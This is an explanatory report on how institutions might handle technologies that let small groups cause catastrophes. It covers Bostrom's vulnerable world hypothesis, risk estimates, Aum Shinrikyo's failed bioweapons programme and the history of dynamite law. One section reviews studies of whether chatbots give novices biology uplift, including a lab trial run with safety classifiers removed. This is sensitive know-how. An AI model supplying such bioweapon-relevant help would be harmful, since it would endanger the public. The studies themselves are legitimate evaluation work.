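# How institutions can adapt to technologies that let small groups cause catastrophes

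## How technology can give small groups the destructive power of states

Asymmetric destructive power is the ability of a few people with modest means to do damage far beyond what others can easily prevent or repair. So far, only states have caused destruction on the largest scale, because only they could pay for the plants, laboratories and armies it required. Some scientists and philosophers expect biotechnology, and perhaps artificial intelligence and other fields, to make such destruction less dependent on a state's resources. The institutions that manage dangerous technologies (regulators, police forces, research funders, treaty bodies) have mostly learned their work from accidents and abuses. Relying on that approach would become dangerous, because the first abuse could kill millions.

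### Easy nukes

The best-known statement of the problem is a thought experiment about nuclear weapons in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he conceived the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Later research showed that nobody can build a bomb without kilograms of fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), which is hard and costly to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

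In this imagined history, Szilard sees at once that he must keep the discovery secret, but he has no way to do so. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he gives them a reason, and explaining the reason spreads the secret. Suppose he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. The dismissed physicists then wonder what the danger is, and some of them work it out. One tells a friend to show off his knowledge, and another publishes because she thinks the ban does more harm than good. Scientists abroad make the same discovery independently.

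Controlling the ingredients would work no better. Governments might be willing to ban glass and confiscate batteries after a few cities had been destroyed, but fragments of glass would remain scattered across the landscape for years. Bostrom's optimistic scenario ends with abandoned cities, no electricity, constant police raids and summary execution for people who keep forbidden materials. In his pessimistic scenario, societies break into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody left can assemble one.

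None of this happened, because physics, not government policy, rules out the easy method. Policy did matter afterwards, and Bostrom gives treaties and anti-proliferation efforts part of the credit for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. He knows of no non-state group believed to have had one. But the treaties could target the equipment that nuclear weapons require. The cosmologist Martin Rees notes in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article he wrote with the psychologist Steven Pinker, that this equipment is elaborate and conspicuous, whereas biotechnology works on a small scale with tools that also have peaceful uses.

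The scarcity of fissile material has kept small groups from building nuclear weapons. The energy itself is cheap, as the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. A kilotonne of explosive yield is a little over 4 trillion joules, or more than a million kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly $50,000 at a wholesale electricity price of about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. One modern American thermonuclear bomb costs even less, about $8,000 per kilotonne. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in today's money, far more than the price of the energy they released. Nielsen also recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, thought a crude bomb alarmingly simple to build for anyone who already had the fissile material. Different physical constants, or some overlooked process, might have removed that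 obstacle.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed, or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

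The world is in that condition today. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Murder, for example, continues in countries that try hard to stop it. States also have no dependable way to solve collective problems with one another when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely too. Most people and governments largely pursue money, status, power and comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act to destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

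What Bostrom calls "devastation" is a catastrophe that kills at least 15 per cent of the world's people, cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade, or does equally serious harm. As a share of population, that death toll would be more than double that of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The Great Depression cut world output by at most about 15 per cent, and the economy recovered most of the loss within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold this high so that the loss would be grave enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic preventive measures.

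A Type-1 vulnerability, such as "easy nukes", is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes civilisational devastation extremely likely in the semi-anarchic default condition. Even a small number of people willing to cause such destruction could be enough. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing, whether from ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, or curiosity. One in a million would be about 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He offers no survey to support this figure, so it is best read as an illustration.

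Even a large error in the estimated number of willing attackers, the residual, would have a fairly small effect on the estimated risk. Nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker, a hundred or ten thousand to cause devastation. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, and estimates that halving the residual would then cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. In the illustrative case, halving the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 shortens the range, counted from one person, from 3.9 powers of ten to 3.6. This removes about 8 per cent of the cases in which there are enough willing attackers.

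### Ease against destructiveness

Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does, and more of one can make up for less of the other. Bostrom compares two cases. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people work for a year to make a single bulky device of a few kilotons. This might not quite amount to a civilisational vulnerability. Most cities would probably survive, although well-resourced groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, or al-Qaeda in 2001, would have become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same effort produces a biological agent that can kill billions from a single point of release. Bostrom expects civilisation to last only a few years in this case, because one group succeeding anywhere would be enough to end it. Aum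 Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them.

Killing 15 per cent of the world's 8 billion people would mean 1.2 billion deaths. If each attack killed a million people, it would take 1,200 attacks to reach that figure, and the toll would rise only slowly if police stopped many of the plots. A single attack with an agent that kills billions would reach it immediately. A city-destroying bomb that anyone could make in an afternoon would also threaten civilisation. No single bomber could do that much damage, but hundreds of people would each destroy a city without having to coordinate.

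Even a world with "moderately easy nukes" would be intolerable, because a handful of people could still destroy the centre of a city, and no government could easily prevent or repair that. Asymmetric destructive power is therefore a wider category than Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, and institutions have reason to worry long before technology reaches his threshold. Techniques can also become easier over time, so one that only a few specialist laboratories can use at first may later be within reach of people nobody has screened. The first draft of the human genome came from an international project with a budget of $3 billion. Two decades later, Rees notes, sequencing a genome cost less than $1,000, and laboratories could synthesise genes and even simple genomes from scratch.

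### Attacks, accidents and first strikes

Catastrophes can also happen without anyone intending them. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new thermonuclear device would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how part of the fuel would behave. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation rather than the atmospheric one. He gives a separate label, Type-0, to a technology with a hidden risk that would cause devastation even if everyone involved acted with ordinary care and coordinated well.

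Small groups could cause a catastrophe by accident as well as by attack. In his conference paper *Existential Risks*, Rees defines his concern as misuse by "rather few individuals", whether "by error or by design", and he regularly pairs "bioterror" with "bioerror". A laboratory that can create a dangerous pathogen can also let it escape. The 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain began with a leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey. Because an accident requires capability but no intent to harm, the rarity of murderous motives gives no protection against it.

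New technology could also make states more likely to use the weapons they already have. Suppose a new sensor let each of two nuclear powers track the other's missile submarines, so that neither could count on being able to retaliate. Both would then have reason to strike first, for fear that the other was about to. Bostrom calls this scenario "safe first strike" and classes it as a Type-2a vulnerability. (His Type-2b covers harms such as a much more severe version of global warming, in which a great many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons.) Only a few actors have the capability in "safe first strike", and the danger comes from incentives that would move a normal government to attack. If only one in a million actors able to launch such a strike would choose to, a handful of nuclear powers would be little cause for alarm, but the same proportion would be fatal in "easy nukes",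 where so many people hold the capability.

Governments, and even terrorist groups with definite political aims, have reason not to release a pathogen, because nobody can predict where it will spread. This uncertainty might not deter the person Rees fears more, a loner with biological expertise who thinks there are too many people on the planet and does not care which of them die. This report is about small actors, meaning individuals or groups without the resources of a state, and covers their accidents as well as their attacks. It discusses states mainly as the bodies that have to restrain these actors.

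### How the idea developed

Others had put forward versions of the idea in the two decades before Bostrom defined it. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the future doesn't need us". The Register (2000) reported that Joy feared destructive self-replication arising from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought these fields more dangerous than the weapons of mass destruction of the 20th century because they do not require anything on the same massive scale. Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology* quotes him calling the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". It also reports his complaint that scientists had begun the Pugwash conferences on arms control about 15 years too late, in 1957, and that the same delay was happening again.

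In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees argued that single individuals would come to hold destructive power that had belonged to the leaders of nuclear states. He gave civilisation even odds of surviving the century, a figure that Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called "pretty much guesswork". Rees also made a public bet that bioterror or bioerror would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. Pinker took the other side in 2017. They had not settled the bet by June 2021, because they could not rule out that Covid-19 had come from a laboratory. Myhrvold (2013), a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, made the boldest claim, that private parties might gain weapons as destructive as any nation's, or more so. This is weak evidence, but it shows how far the idea had spread outside academic philosophy.

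The terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin draws on history in *Power to the People* (2020). She distinguishes closed technological revolutions, in which states and elites keep control of a new capability such as nuclear weapons, from open ones, in which the public can buy, modify and repurpose it. She calls the effect of open revolutions on violent groups "lethal empowerment", and her main cases are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. The weapons that spread this way tend to be cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, useful for several purposes, and somewhat less advanced than the newest technology. Unlike Bostrom's cases, Cronin's actually happened, but neither dynamite nor the Kalashnikov gave a small group anything close to the power to devastate civilisation, which is Bostrom's threshold. Her history therefore supports the claim that weapons spread, but leaves open whether the worst ones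 will.

Nielsen calls the extreme case "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, easily executed procedures that are close to ungovernable and could end humanity or at least do catastrophic damage across the world. The word "recipe" emphasizes the role of knowledge. He observes that people seldom find new weapons by chance, because they use a better understanding of nature to direct the search. The fact that a given catastrophe has never occurred naturally in billions of years of random trials is therefore little reassurance that people couldn't cause it.

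### Four responses and an open question

The vulnerable world hypothesis predicts devastation only if technology keeps advancing and the semi-anarchic default condition persists. Bostrom's four possible responses each remove part of these conditions. The first is to restrict technological development. The second is to change people's motives so that no large population has the usual human range of them. The third is preventive policing, the capacity to detect and stop illegal acts before anyone commits them, which in its most demanding form implies mass surveillance. The fourth is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate where their security is at stake.

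Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Arguing for it is not his main purpose, and he says only that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its destruction near-inevitable, even with policing and governance as weak as they are now. He treats the two as ends of a range of many positions. He has no proof for either, but warns against dismissing the vulnerable world because it sounds absurd. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, wrongly declared, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

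Nielsen thinks that whether a recipe for ruin exists depends on the laws of physics, current technology, and the condition of the world in which somebody tries the recipe. For instance, whether a pathogen can start a pandemic depends partly on how well the immune systems it meets can make antibodies against it. He once assumed that physics and technology alone settled the question.

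## Judging whether a technology puts catastrophe within reach of a few

Regulators and research funders have to judge particular technologies without knowing whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. A rough estimate of the danger from deliberate attack needs three numbers:

*expected catastrophes a year = people able to act × share of them who try in a year × chance that an attempt succeeds*

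Suppose one million people could carry out a catastrophic attack, one in a million of them tries each year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Multiplying these gives 0.1 catastrophes a year, or one a decade on average. If attempts are independent and the yearly rate *r* stays constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*), which is about 10 per cent for one year and 63 per cent for ten. If cheaper equipment and clearer instructions raise the number of people able to attack to ten million, while the share who try and the success rate stay the same, the rate rises to one catastrophe a year and the chance of at least one in a single year rises to 63 per cent.

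### Guesses and dependence

An institution can estimate the number of able people from indirect evidence, such as how many scientists publish on a technique. Past attempts and laboratory trials provide some evidence about success rates. The share who try is mostly a guess, because nobody has counted the people who want to commit mass murder. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would act if the means were easy. That figure differs from the number who try in a year, since someone who would use a weapon that took an afternoon to make may not spend three years learning to make one.

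The three inputs tend to rise together. When a technique gets easier, more people can use it, more of those willing to do harm think it is worth trying, and more attempts succeed. If all three inputs triple, the rate rises 27-fold, from 0.1 to 2.7 a year.

Dependence between skill and intent can also lower the result. An institution that uses the share of would-be attackers in the general population assumes that skilled people are as likely as anyone else to attempt mass murder. Long training and close contact with colleagues may deter or expose some who would. If skilled people were only a tenth as likely to try, the rate would fall to 0.01 a year. But some people acquire a skill because they want to attack, which raises the rate.

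Attacks may also come in clusters. Bostrom expects a first attack to make the idea familiar everywhere, so that others are more likely to copy it. At the same average rate, clustering makes any given decade more likely to pass without a catastrophe, but leaves less time to respond after the first one.

Uncertainty about the rate itself has a similar effect. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.2 a year or zero. The average is still 0.1, but the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 43 per cent instead of 63, because there is a 50 per cent chance that there is no danger. The lower figure should not reassure an institution much, since the chance is 86 per cent if the rate is 0.2.

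### Why halving the number of willing attackers may achieve little

In the simple estimate, halving the share of people who try also halves the rate, which lowers the ten-year chance from 63 to 39 per cent. Bostrom estimates that it would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the number of attackers needed to cause devastation is so uncertain. He describes the uncertainty only as "several orders of magnitude", but his percentages fit a range of three to six. Halving is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2), which is a tenth of a range three orders wide and a twentieth of one six orders wide.

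The two answers differ because the simple estimate treats the rate as known and puts it at one catastrophe a decade, close to the point where halving it lowers the chance of catastrophe the most. Halving would help far less if the rate were ten a year, because disaster would still be practically certain, or one in 100,000 years, because there would be little risk to remove. Suppose instead that the expected number of catastrophes in the next decade could be anything from a thousandth to a thousand, with each order of magnitude equally likely. The chance of at least one is then about 54 per cent, and halving the number of willing attackers lowers it only to 49 per cent.

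This suggests that institutions should look first for measures that could cut the danger a hundredfold or more. But this conclusion depends on the range being wide. If evidence narrowed it to a single order of magnitude, halving the residual could remove as much as 30 per cent of the risk. Bostrom also makes an exception for the first few years of a technology, when perhaps only specialists in one type of laboratory can use it. Screening applicants to those laboratories more closely could then noticeably reduce the risk and buy time for other measures.

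### A model of how long civilisations last

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used similar arithmetic to examine whether biotechnology could explain why nobody has detected other civilisations. In his model, *E* is the number of people or other entities that can end civilisation, and *P* is the chance that each of them does so in a given year, whether through malice, accident or folly. The chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the median survival time is roughly 0.7 divided by *E* × *P*.

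Sotos puts *E* at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how far biotechnology might raise it, he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. Almost 180,000 authors had written five or more such papers. He argues that a few innovations could quickly bring *E* to 10,000. If each of those 10,000 people had a one in ten million chance of acting in a year, civilisation would have a median survival time of about 700 years and a 1 per cent chance of ending within ten years. If access spread so that *E* grew by 1 per cent a year, a median survival time of 600 years would fall to 190.

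Sotos's most worrying case is a future in which hospitals around the world employ a million people who routinely write genetic programs for individual patients and package them in viruses. If each of them could end civilisation, keeping the risk to 1 per cent over ten years would require each person's yearly chance of doing so to be less than one in a billion. Sotos thinks human nature may make that impossible.

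The formula is sound if people act independently, the weapon never fails, and the first use ends civilisation, but these are severe assumptions. The technique that would give geneticists this power does not exist, and Sotos concedes that far fewer than 180,000 people engineer artificial organisms. The result also depends heavily on his inputs. If all 180,000 authors had the power and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it each year, the median survival time would be less than four years. The model is more useful for showing how low *P* would have to be than for predicting how long civilisation will last.

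Sotos also claims that his survival times are a best case because any variation in *P* around its average would shorten them, but this is true only of differences between people, not of uncertainty about the average itself. If 10,000 people each have a one in 10,000 chance of acting in a given year, civilisation has a 37 per cent chance of surviving that year. If one of them is certain to act and the rest never would, the average is the same, but the chance of survival is zero. Uncertainty about the average lengthens the median survival time, as in the case where the rate was either 0.2 or zero. Since nobody knows *P*, his figures are not a best case.

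### What Aum Shinrikyo's failures show

The best evidence on success rates comes from the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists and was willing to kill at random. The nonproliferation scholar Philipp Bleek writes in *CNS Issue Brief* that the cult ran the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered, and that the programme failed. The study *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with key members, some of them on death row in Japan.

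Aum Shinrikyo did better with chemistry, killing about a dozen people in its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained why at the launch of the study's first edition. A properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, he said, but for biology "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Sarin was easier for the cult to make than a biological weapon, but it was less able to cause a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale because chemical agents do not reproduce.

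Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not deter the cult. This matters for the estimate because a group that keeps trying can have a much higher chance of success than any single attempt. A group that makes ten independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A group that learns from its failures would have an even higher chance.

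Bleek counts only one other known non-state effort to make biological weapons and spread them as an aerosol, or to use anthrax: the letters posted to American media and politicians in 2001. They killed five people, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them. On that account, one trained insider succeeded where a rich organisation had failed. Two cases are far too few to give a success rate, but they suggest that an institution should estimate the chance of success separately for specialists and outsiders.

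### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

Danzig's "hands-on feel" is an example of tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and cannot easily write down. If outsiders fail mainly because they lack it, better instructions will not help them much. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale says that nobody can learn from a textbook alone how to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it next time.

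Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do well on written tests of this skill. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The Hindustan Times reports that leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent. Models also help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

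*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from an experiment in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them the leading models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, and limited the other 76 to the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Four people with the models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five people without them (6.6 per cent).

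This result leaves open whether the models helped. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they later pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

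For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. According to Hong and colleagues, the respondents forecast that novices would have a 27 per cent chance of success with AI models and 12 per cent without. They expected AI to help much more than it did, and they also overestimated what novices could do. Institutions that rely on experts to estimate the chance of success should allow for similar errors.

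Still, five novices without any AI completed the core tasks in eight weeks, which is evidence against the idea that such work always requires years of apprenticeship. But completing these tasks is far from causing a catastrophe. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and participants did the tasks separately without joining them into one process. An attacker would have to find the materials, set up the laboratory, link the steps, and then produce and release something that spreads and kills.

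Why the models helped so little is also in dispute. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. The 2026 models gave more accurate advice, which suggests that the trial partly measured a defect that developers are correcting. The comparison tests only the advice, though. To find out what novices can do with it would require another laboratory trial with newer models and enough participants to detect a moderate effect.

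Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. Their judgement deserves weight because they have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, but it is not experimental evidence. Aum Shinrikyo's failure is evidence against their view, although it dates from the 1990s, before the tools became cheap and chatbots could help. Institutions have reason to treat tacit knowledge as a real barrier that is probably getting lower.

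### The case for doubt

Some sceptics reject the premise that destruction is getting easier for small groups. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that people often claim this about guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also cites a 2018 index of weapons' lethality through history by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk. The index rises ever faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons require large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can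 do.

A reader of Hanson's post replied that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build. This is fair, but stealing a nuclear weapon is hard, and more destructive weapons have usually required more money and people. The historical record is evidence against the idea that small groups have been gaining power steadily, but it is less useful for judging whether a sudden change could happen. Someone looking at a chart of weapons up to 1944 would not have predicted the atomic bomb, and an engineered pathogen could do damage far out of proportion to its cost because it copies itself.

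The sceptics can also point to failed predictions. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that after Aum Shinrikyo's attacks, several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty terrorist attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No such attack occurred. The forecasters were mostly right about motive, since groups did seek such weapons, but they overestimated how many would try or how often they would succeed.

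Pinker bet against Rees on similar grounds. He thinks that very few people have both the skill and the wish to carry out such an attack, and that most of those would need accomplices, who might betray them or turn out to be informers. He is in effect filling in the attack estimate with several small numbers and expects their product to be tiny. Both his reasoning and the attack estimate leave out accidents. If Covid-19 came from a laboratory accident, which is disputed, Rees was right about the casualties even though nobody attacked anyone. An institution therefore needs a second estimate for accidents, which multiplies the number of laboratories doing dangerous work by the yearly chance of an escape from each and the chance that an escape starts an epidemic.

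Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis is the general form of the sceptical position, although he has come to doubt it. He held it implicitly for most of his life, and he thinks it made sense while even medium-scale destruction was very difficult, but that the last century of science has weakened it. He imagines a planet covered in magnesium dust beneath an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. Once they understood enough chemistry, they might be able to set the whole surface alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark. The example shows how a world could seem friendly until its inhabitants learned otherwise, though it proves nothing about Earth, and Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations.

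Nielsen points out that neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because both concern every technology that could ever exist. He adds that people's views depend heavily on their training, so a security expert and an economist have different intuitions about what could go wrong. Hanson also worries about reasoning from extreme cases, because scenarios in which too little government ends in disaster have counterparts in which too much government does. An institution can avoid much of this by asking only whether a given technology, with the tools and defences that exist now, is getting closer to being usable by a few.

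### What should change the estimate

The estimated number of people able to cause a catastrophe should rise when a step that required a specialist becomes a service anyone can order, or when a technique spreads from a handful of laboratories to thousands. It should fall if researchers find that an essential step depends on a scarce material, or if competent teams cannot reproduce a published method. Sotos also treats a working defence as reducing the number of people able to end civilisation, but only once it is in place. A vaccine, for example, must be manufactured before it can protect anyone.

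Evidence about attempts is scarcer, so each case deserves close study. When police discover a plot, an institution should raise its estimate of how many people try, whether or not the plot could have worked. It should also raise that estimate if there are signs that groups copy one another or keep going after failures, as Aum Shinrikyo did. How far the plotters got helps in estimating the chance of success. A group that never obtained its materials is less alarming than one that failed at the final step.

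When institutions estimate the chance of success, they should give hands-on trials much more weight than written tests, because the results of the two have diverged so far. If the novice trial were repeated with current models and completion rose from 5 to 50 per cent, an institution would have reason to raise its estimate about tenfold for the steps tested, but not for those the trial left out. A large trial that again found little benefit would justify lowering the estimate until better models or automated laboratories became available. A higher score on a virology examination should change the estimate only slightly, but it is a good reason to run the next trial soon.

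## Deciding whether learning from mistakes is still affordable

Once an institution has estimated a danger, it has to choose how to manage it. Institutions usually choose trial and error. They let people use the technology, watch for harm and correct the rules afterwards. Boilers, aircraft and medicines all became safer this way. The alternative is anticipation, which means predicting harm and preventing it. Anticipation is expensive and often wrong, so an institution needs a good reason to prefer it. The main reason given is that some mistakes would do too much harm to be worth learning from.

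### What trial and error needs

David Collingridge, a British scholar who wrote about the control of technology in the early 1980s, called a decision easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the harm it does is small and easy to undo. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes this definition and criticises how Collingridge used it. To learn from a mistake, people must also be able to trace the harm to its cause, so that they know what to change, and have time to make the change before the next trial.

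Technologies that let small groups cause catastrophes can break all of these conditions, most obviously the one about size. An exploding boiler kills people near it, but a pathogen that spreads from person to person can kill people far from where it started.

Errors may also stay hidden for a long time. People can carry an infection across borders before they feel ill. In an early paper on threats to human survival, Bostrom (2002) worried about an engineered virus with a long latency. If a journal publishes a dangerous method, nothing visibly goes wrong until somebody uses it, perhaps years later. Even a visible harm may be hard to trace. The origin of Covid-19 is disputed, so a government that wants to prevent a repeat cannot tell whether to change its rules for laboratories or for the wildlife trade.

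Nobody can reverse a death, and withdrawing knowledge is almost as hard. Bostrom gives the example of Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and instead made a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected. They soon published the result openly, and no later decision could undo that, whether or not it was a mistake.

Finally, there may be too little time between attacks to learn from the first one. A legislature needs months to pass a law, but a first attack with an easy-to-make weapon could inspire others within days. In the "easy nukes" scenario, several more cities would be destroyed while the inquiry into the first explosion was still in its early stages.

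A technology can fail some of these tests and still be manageable. Asbestos did invisible damage for decades and killed a great many people, but the deaths came gradually enough for governments to recognise the cause and ban the material. The size of the harm matters most, because a large enough first error leaves nobody able to apply its lessons.

### Dynamite

Dynamite gave individuals a new power to kill, and institutions learned from the attacks how to manage it. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867 for mining and construction. Cronin's history, introduced above, records dynamite bombings in 52 countries between 1867 and 1934, and in her data attacks rose as the price fell. Anarchist newspapers encouraged the bombers, who killed heads of state and passers-by.

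Each attack still met the conditions for learning. A bomb might wreck a building and kill the people in it, but the rest of the city kept working. The attack was obvious at once. Detectives could examine the debris and ask who had bought the ingredients, and months usually passed before the next explosion.

British explosives law developed in this way. The Explosives Act 1875, which followed a series of fatal accidents, regulated how people made, stored and carried explosives. It was of little use against Irish republican bombers, who began a campaign in British cities in 1881. In April 1883 police found a nitroglycerine workshop in Birmingham, and within days both Houses of Parliament passed the Explosive Substances Act in a single sitting. The Act made it a crime to possess explosives in suspicious circumstances unless the holder could show a lawful purpose, with a penalty of up to 14 years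 in prison. Police no longer had to wait for a bomb to go off or prove its exact target.

The law did not end the campaign at once, and bombers struck the House of Commons and the Tower of London in January 1885. International cooperation came later still, with a conference in Rome in 1898. Britain could survive Parliament being two years late in 1883 because two years of bombing had killed very few people. But survivable attacks can still do serious harm, and Cronin thinks that the wider wave of dynamite attacks helped create the conditions for the First World War.

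### The argument that some errors are unaffordable

The case against relying on trial and error for the most dangerous technologies can be set out in four steps:

1. Trial and error protects a society only if the society survives its early errors well enough to use what they teach.
2. With some technologies, the first serious error could be ruinous.
3. If enough people use such a technology for long enough under ordinary controls, a serious error becomes likely.
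4. Institutions therefore cannot rely on trial and error for these technologies, and have to prevent the first serious error.

Bostrom argues that a reactive approach to existential risks is unworkable because there is no opportunity to learn from such an error. He defines these risks as those that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently cripple its potential. Institutions would need the foresight to recognise new threats and the will to take decisive preventive action, accepting its moral drawbacks and economic costs. He adds that the institutions, norms and habits of fear that people developed by dealing with other hazards may be badly suited to dangers nobody has witnessed.

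His definition excludes Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical disaster, AIDS and both world wars as endurable, since humanity recovered from them or could. Hardly anything a small actor could do today would meet it. To cover a destroyed city or an engineered epidemic that kills millions, the argument needs a lower threshold for ruin.

High-reliability organisations run hazardous operations with very few serious failures. A group at Berkeley began to study them in the mid-1980s. Bourrier (2011) reports in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* that the group noticed the existing literature ignored organisations that could not be allowed to fail even once, because one error would do enough damage to end their whole industry. The group therefore rejected the idea that trial and error is the best way to manage risk. It started with American air traffic control, a Californian electricity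 company and the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers. Two of its members, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, wrote in 1991 of organisations that aim at "trials without errors". Ruin in this sense depends on what a society refuses to tolerate. Civilisation would survive a mid-air collision, but an aviation authority still cannot treat one as a useful experiment.

The third premise follows from arithmetic. Suppose a technology has a 5 per cent chance of a serious incident each year. If the first incident is ruinous, the chance of ruin within 50 years is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Suppose instead that society survives each incident and learns enough from it to halve the yearly rate. The chance of at least one incident in 50 years is still 92 per cent, but the average wait for another grows from 20 years to 40 after the first and 80 after the second. Over the 50 years, society suffers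 about 1.6 incidents on average, compared with 2.5 if the rate had stayed at 5 per cent, and by the end the yearly rate has fallen to about 2 per cent on average.

Many real technologies lie between these two cases, because only some of their incidents would be ruinous. If one incident in ten would be ruinous, the chance of ruin over 50 years is 22 per cent without learning and 15 per cent with it. Learning removes only about a third of the risk because the early incidents happen before society has learned much. To keep the chance of ruin below 1 per cent over 50 years, an institution would have to hold the yearly chance below about one in 5,000 from the start.

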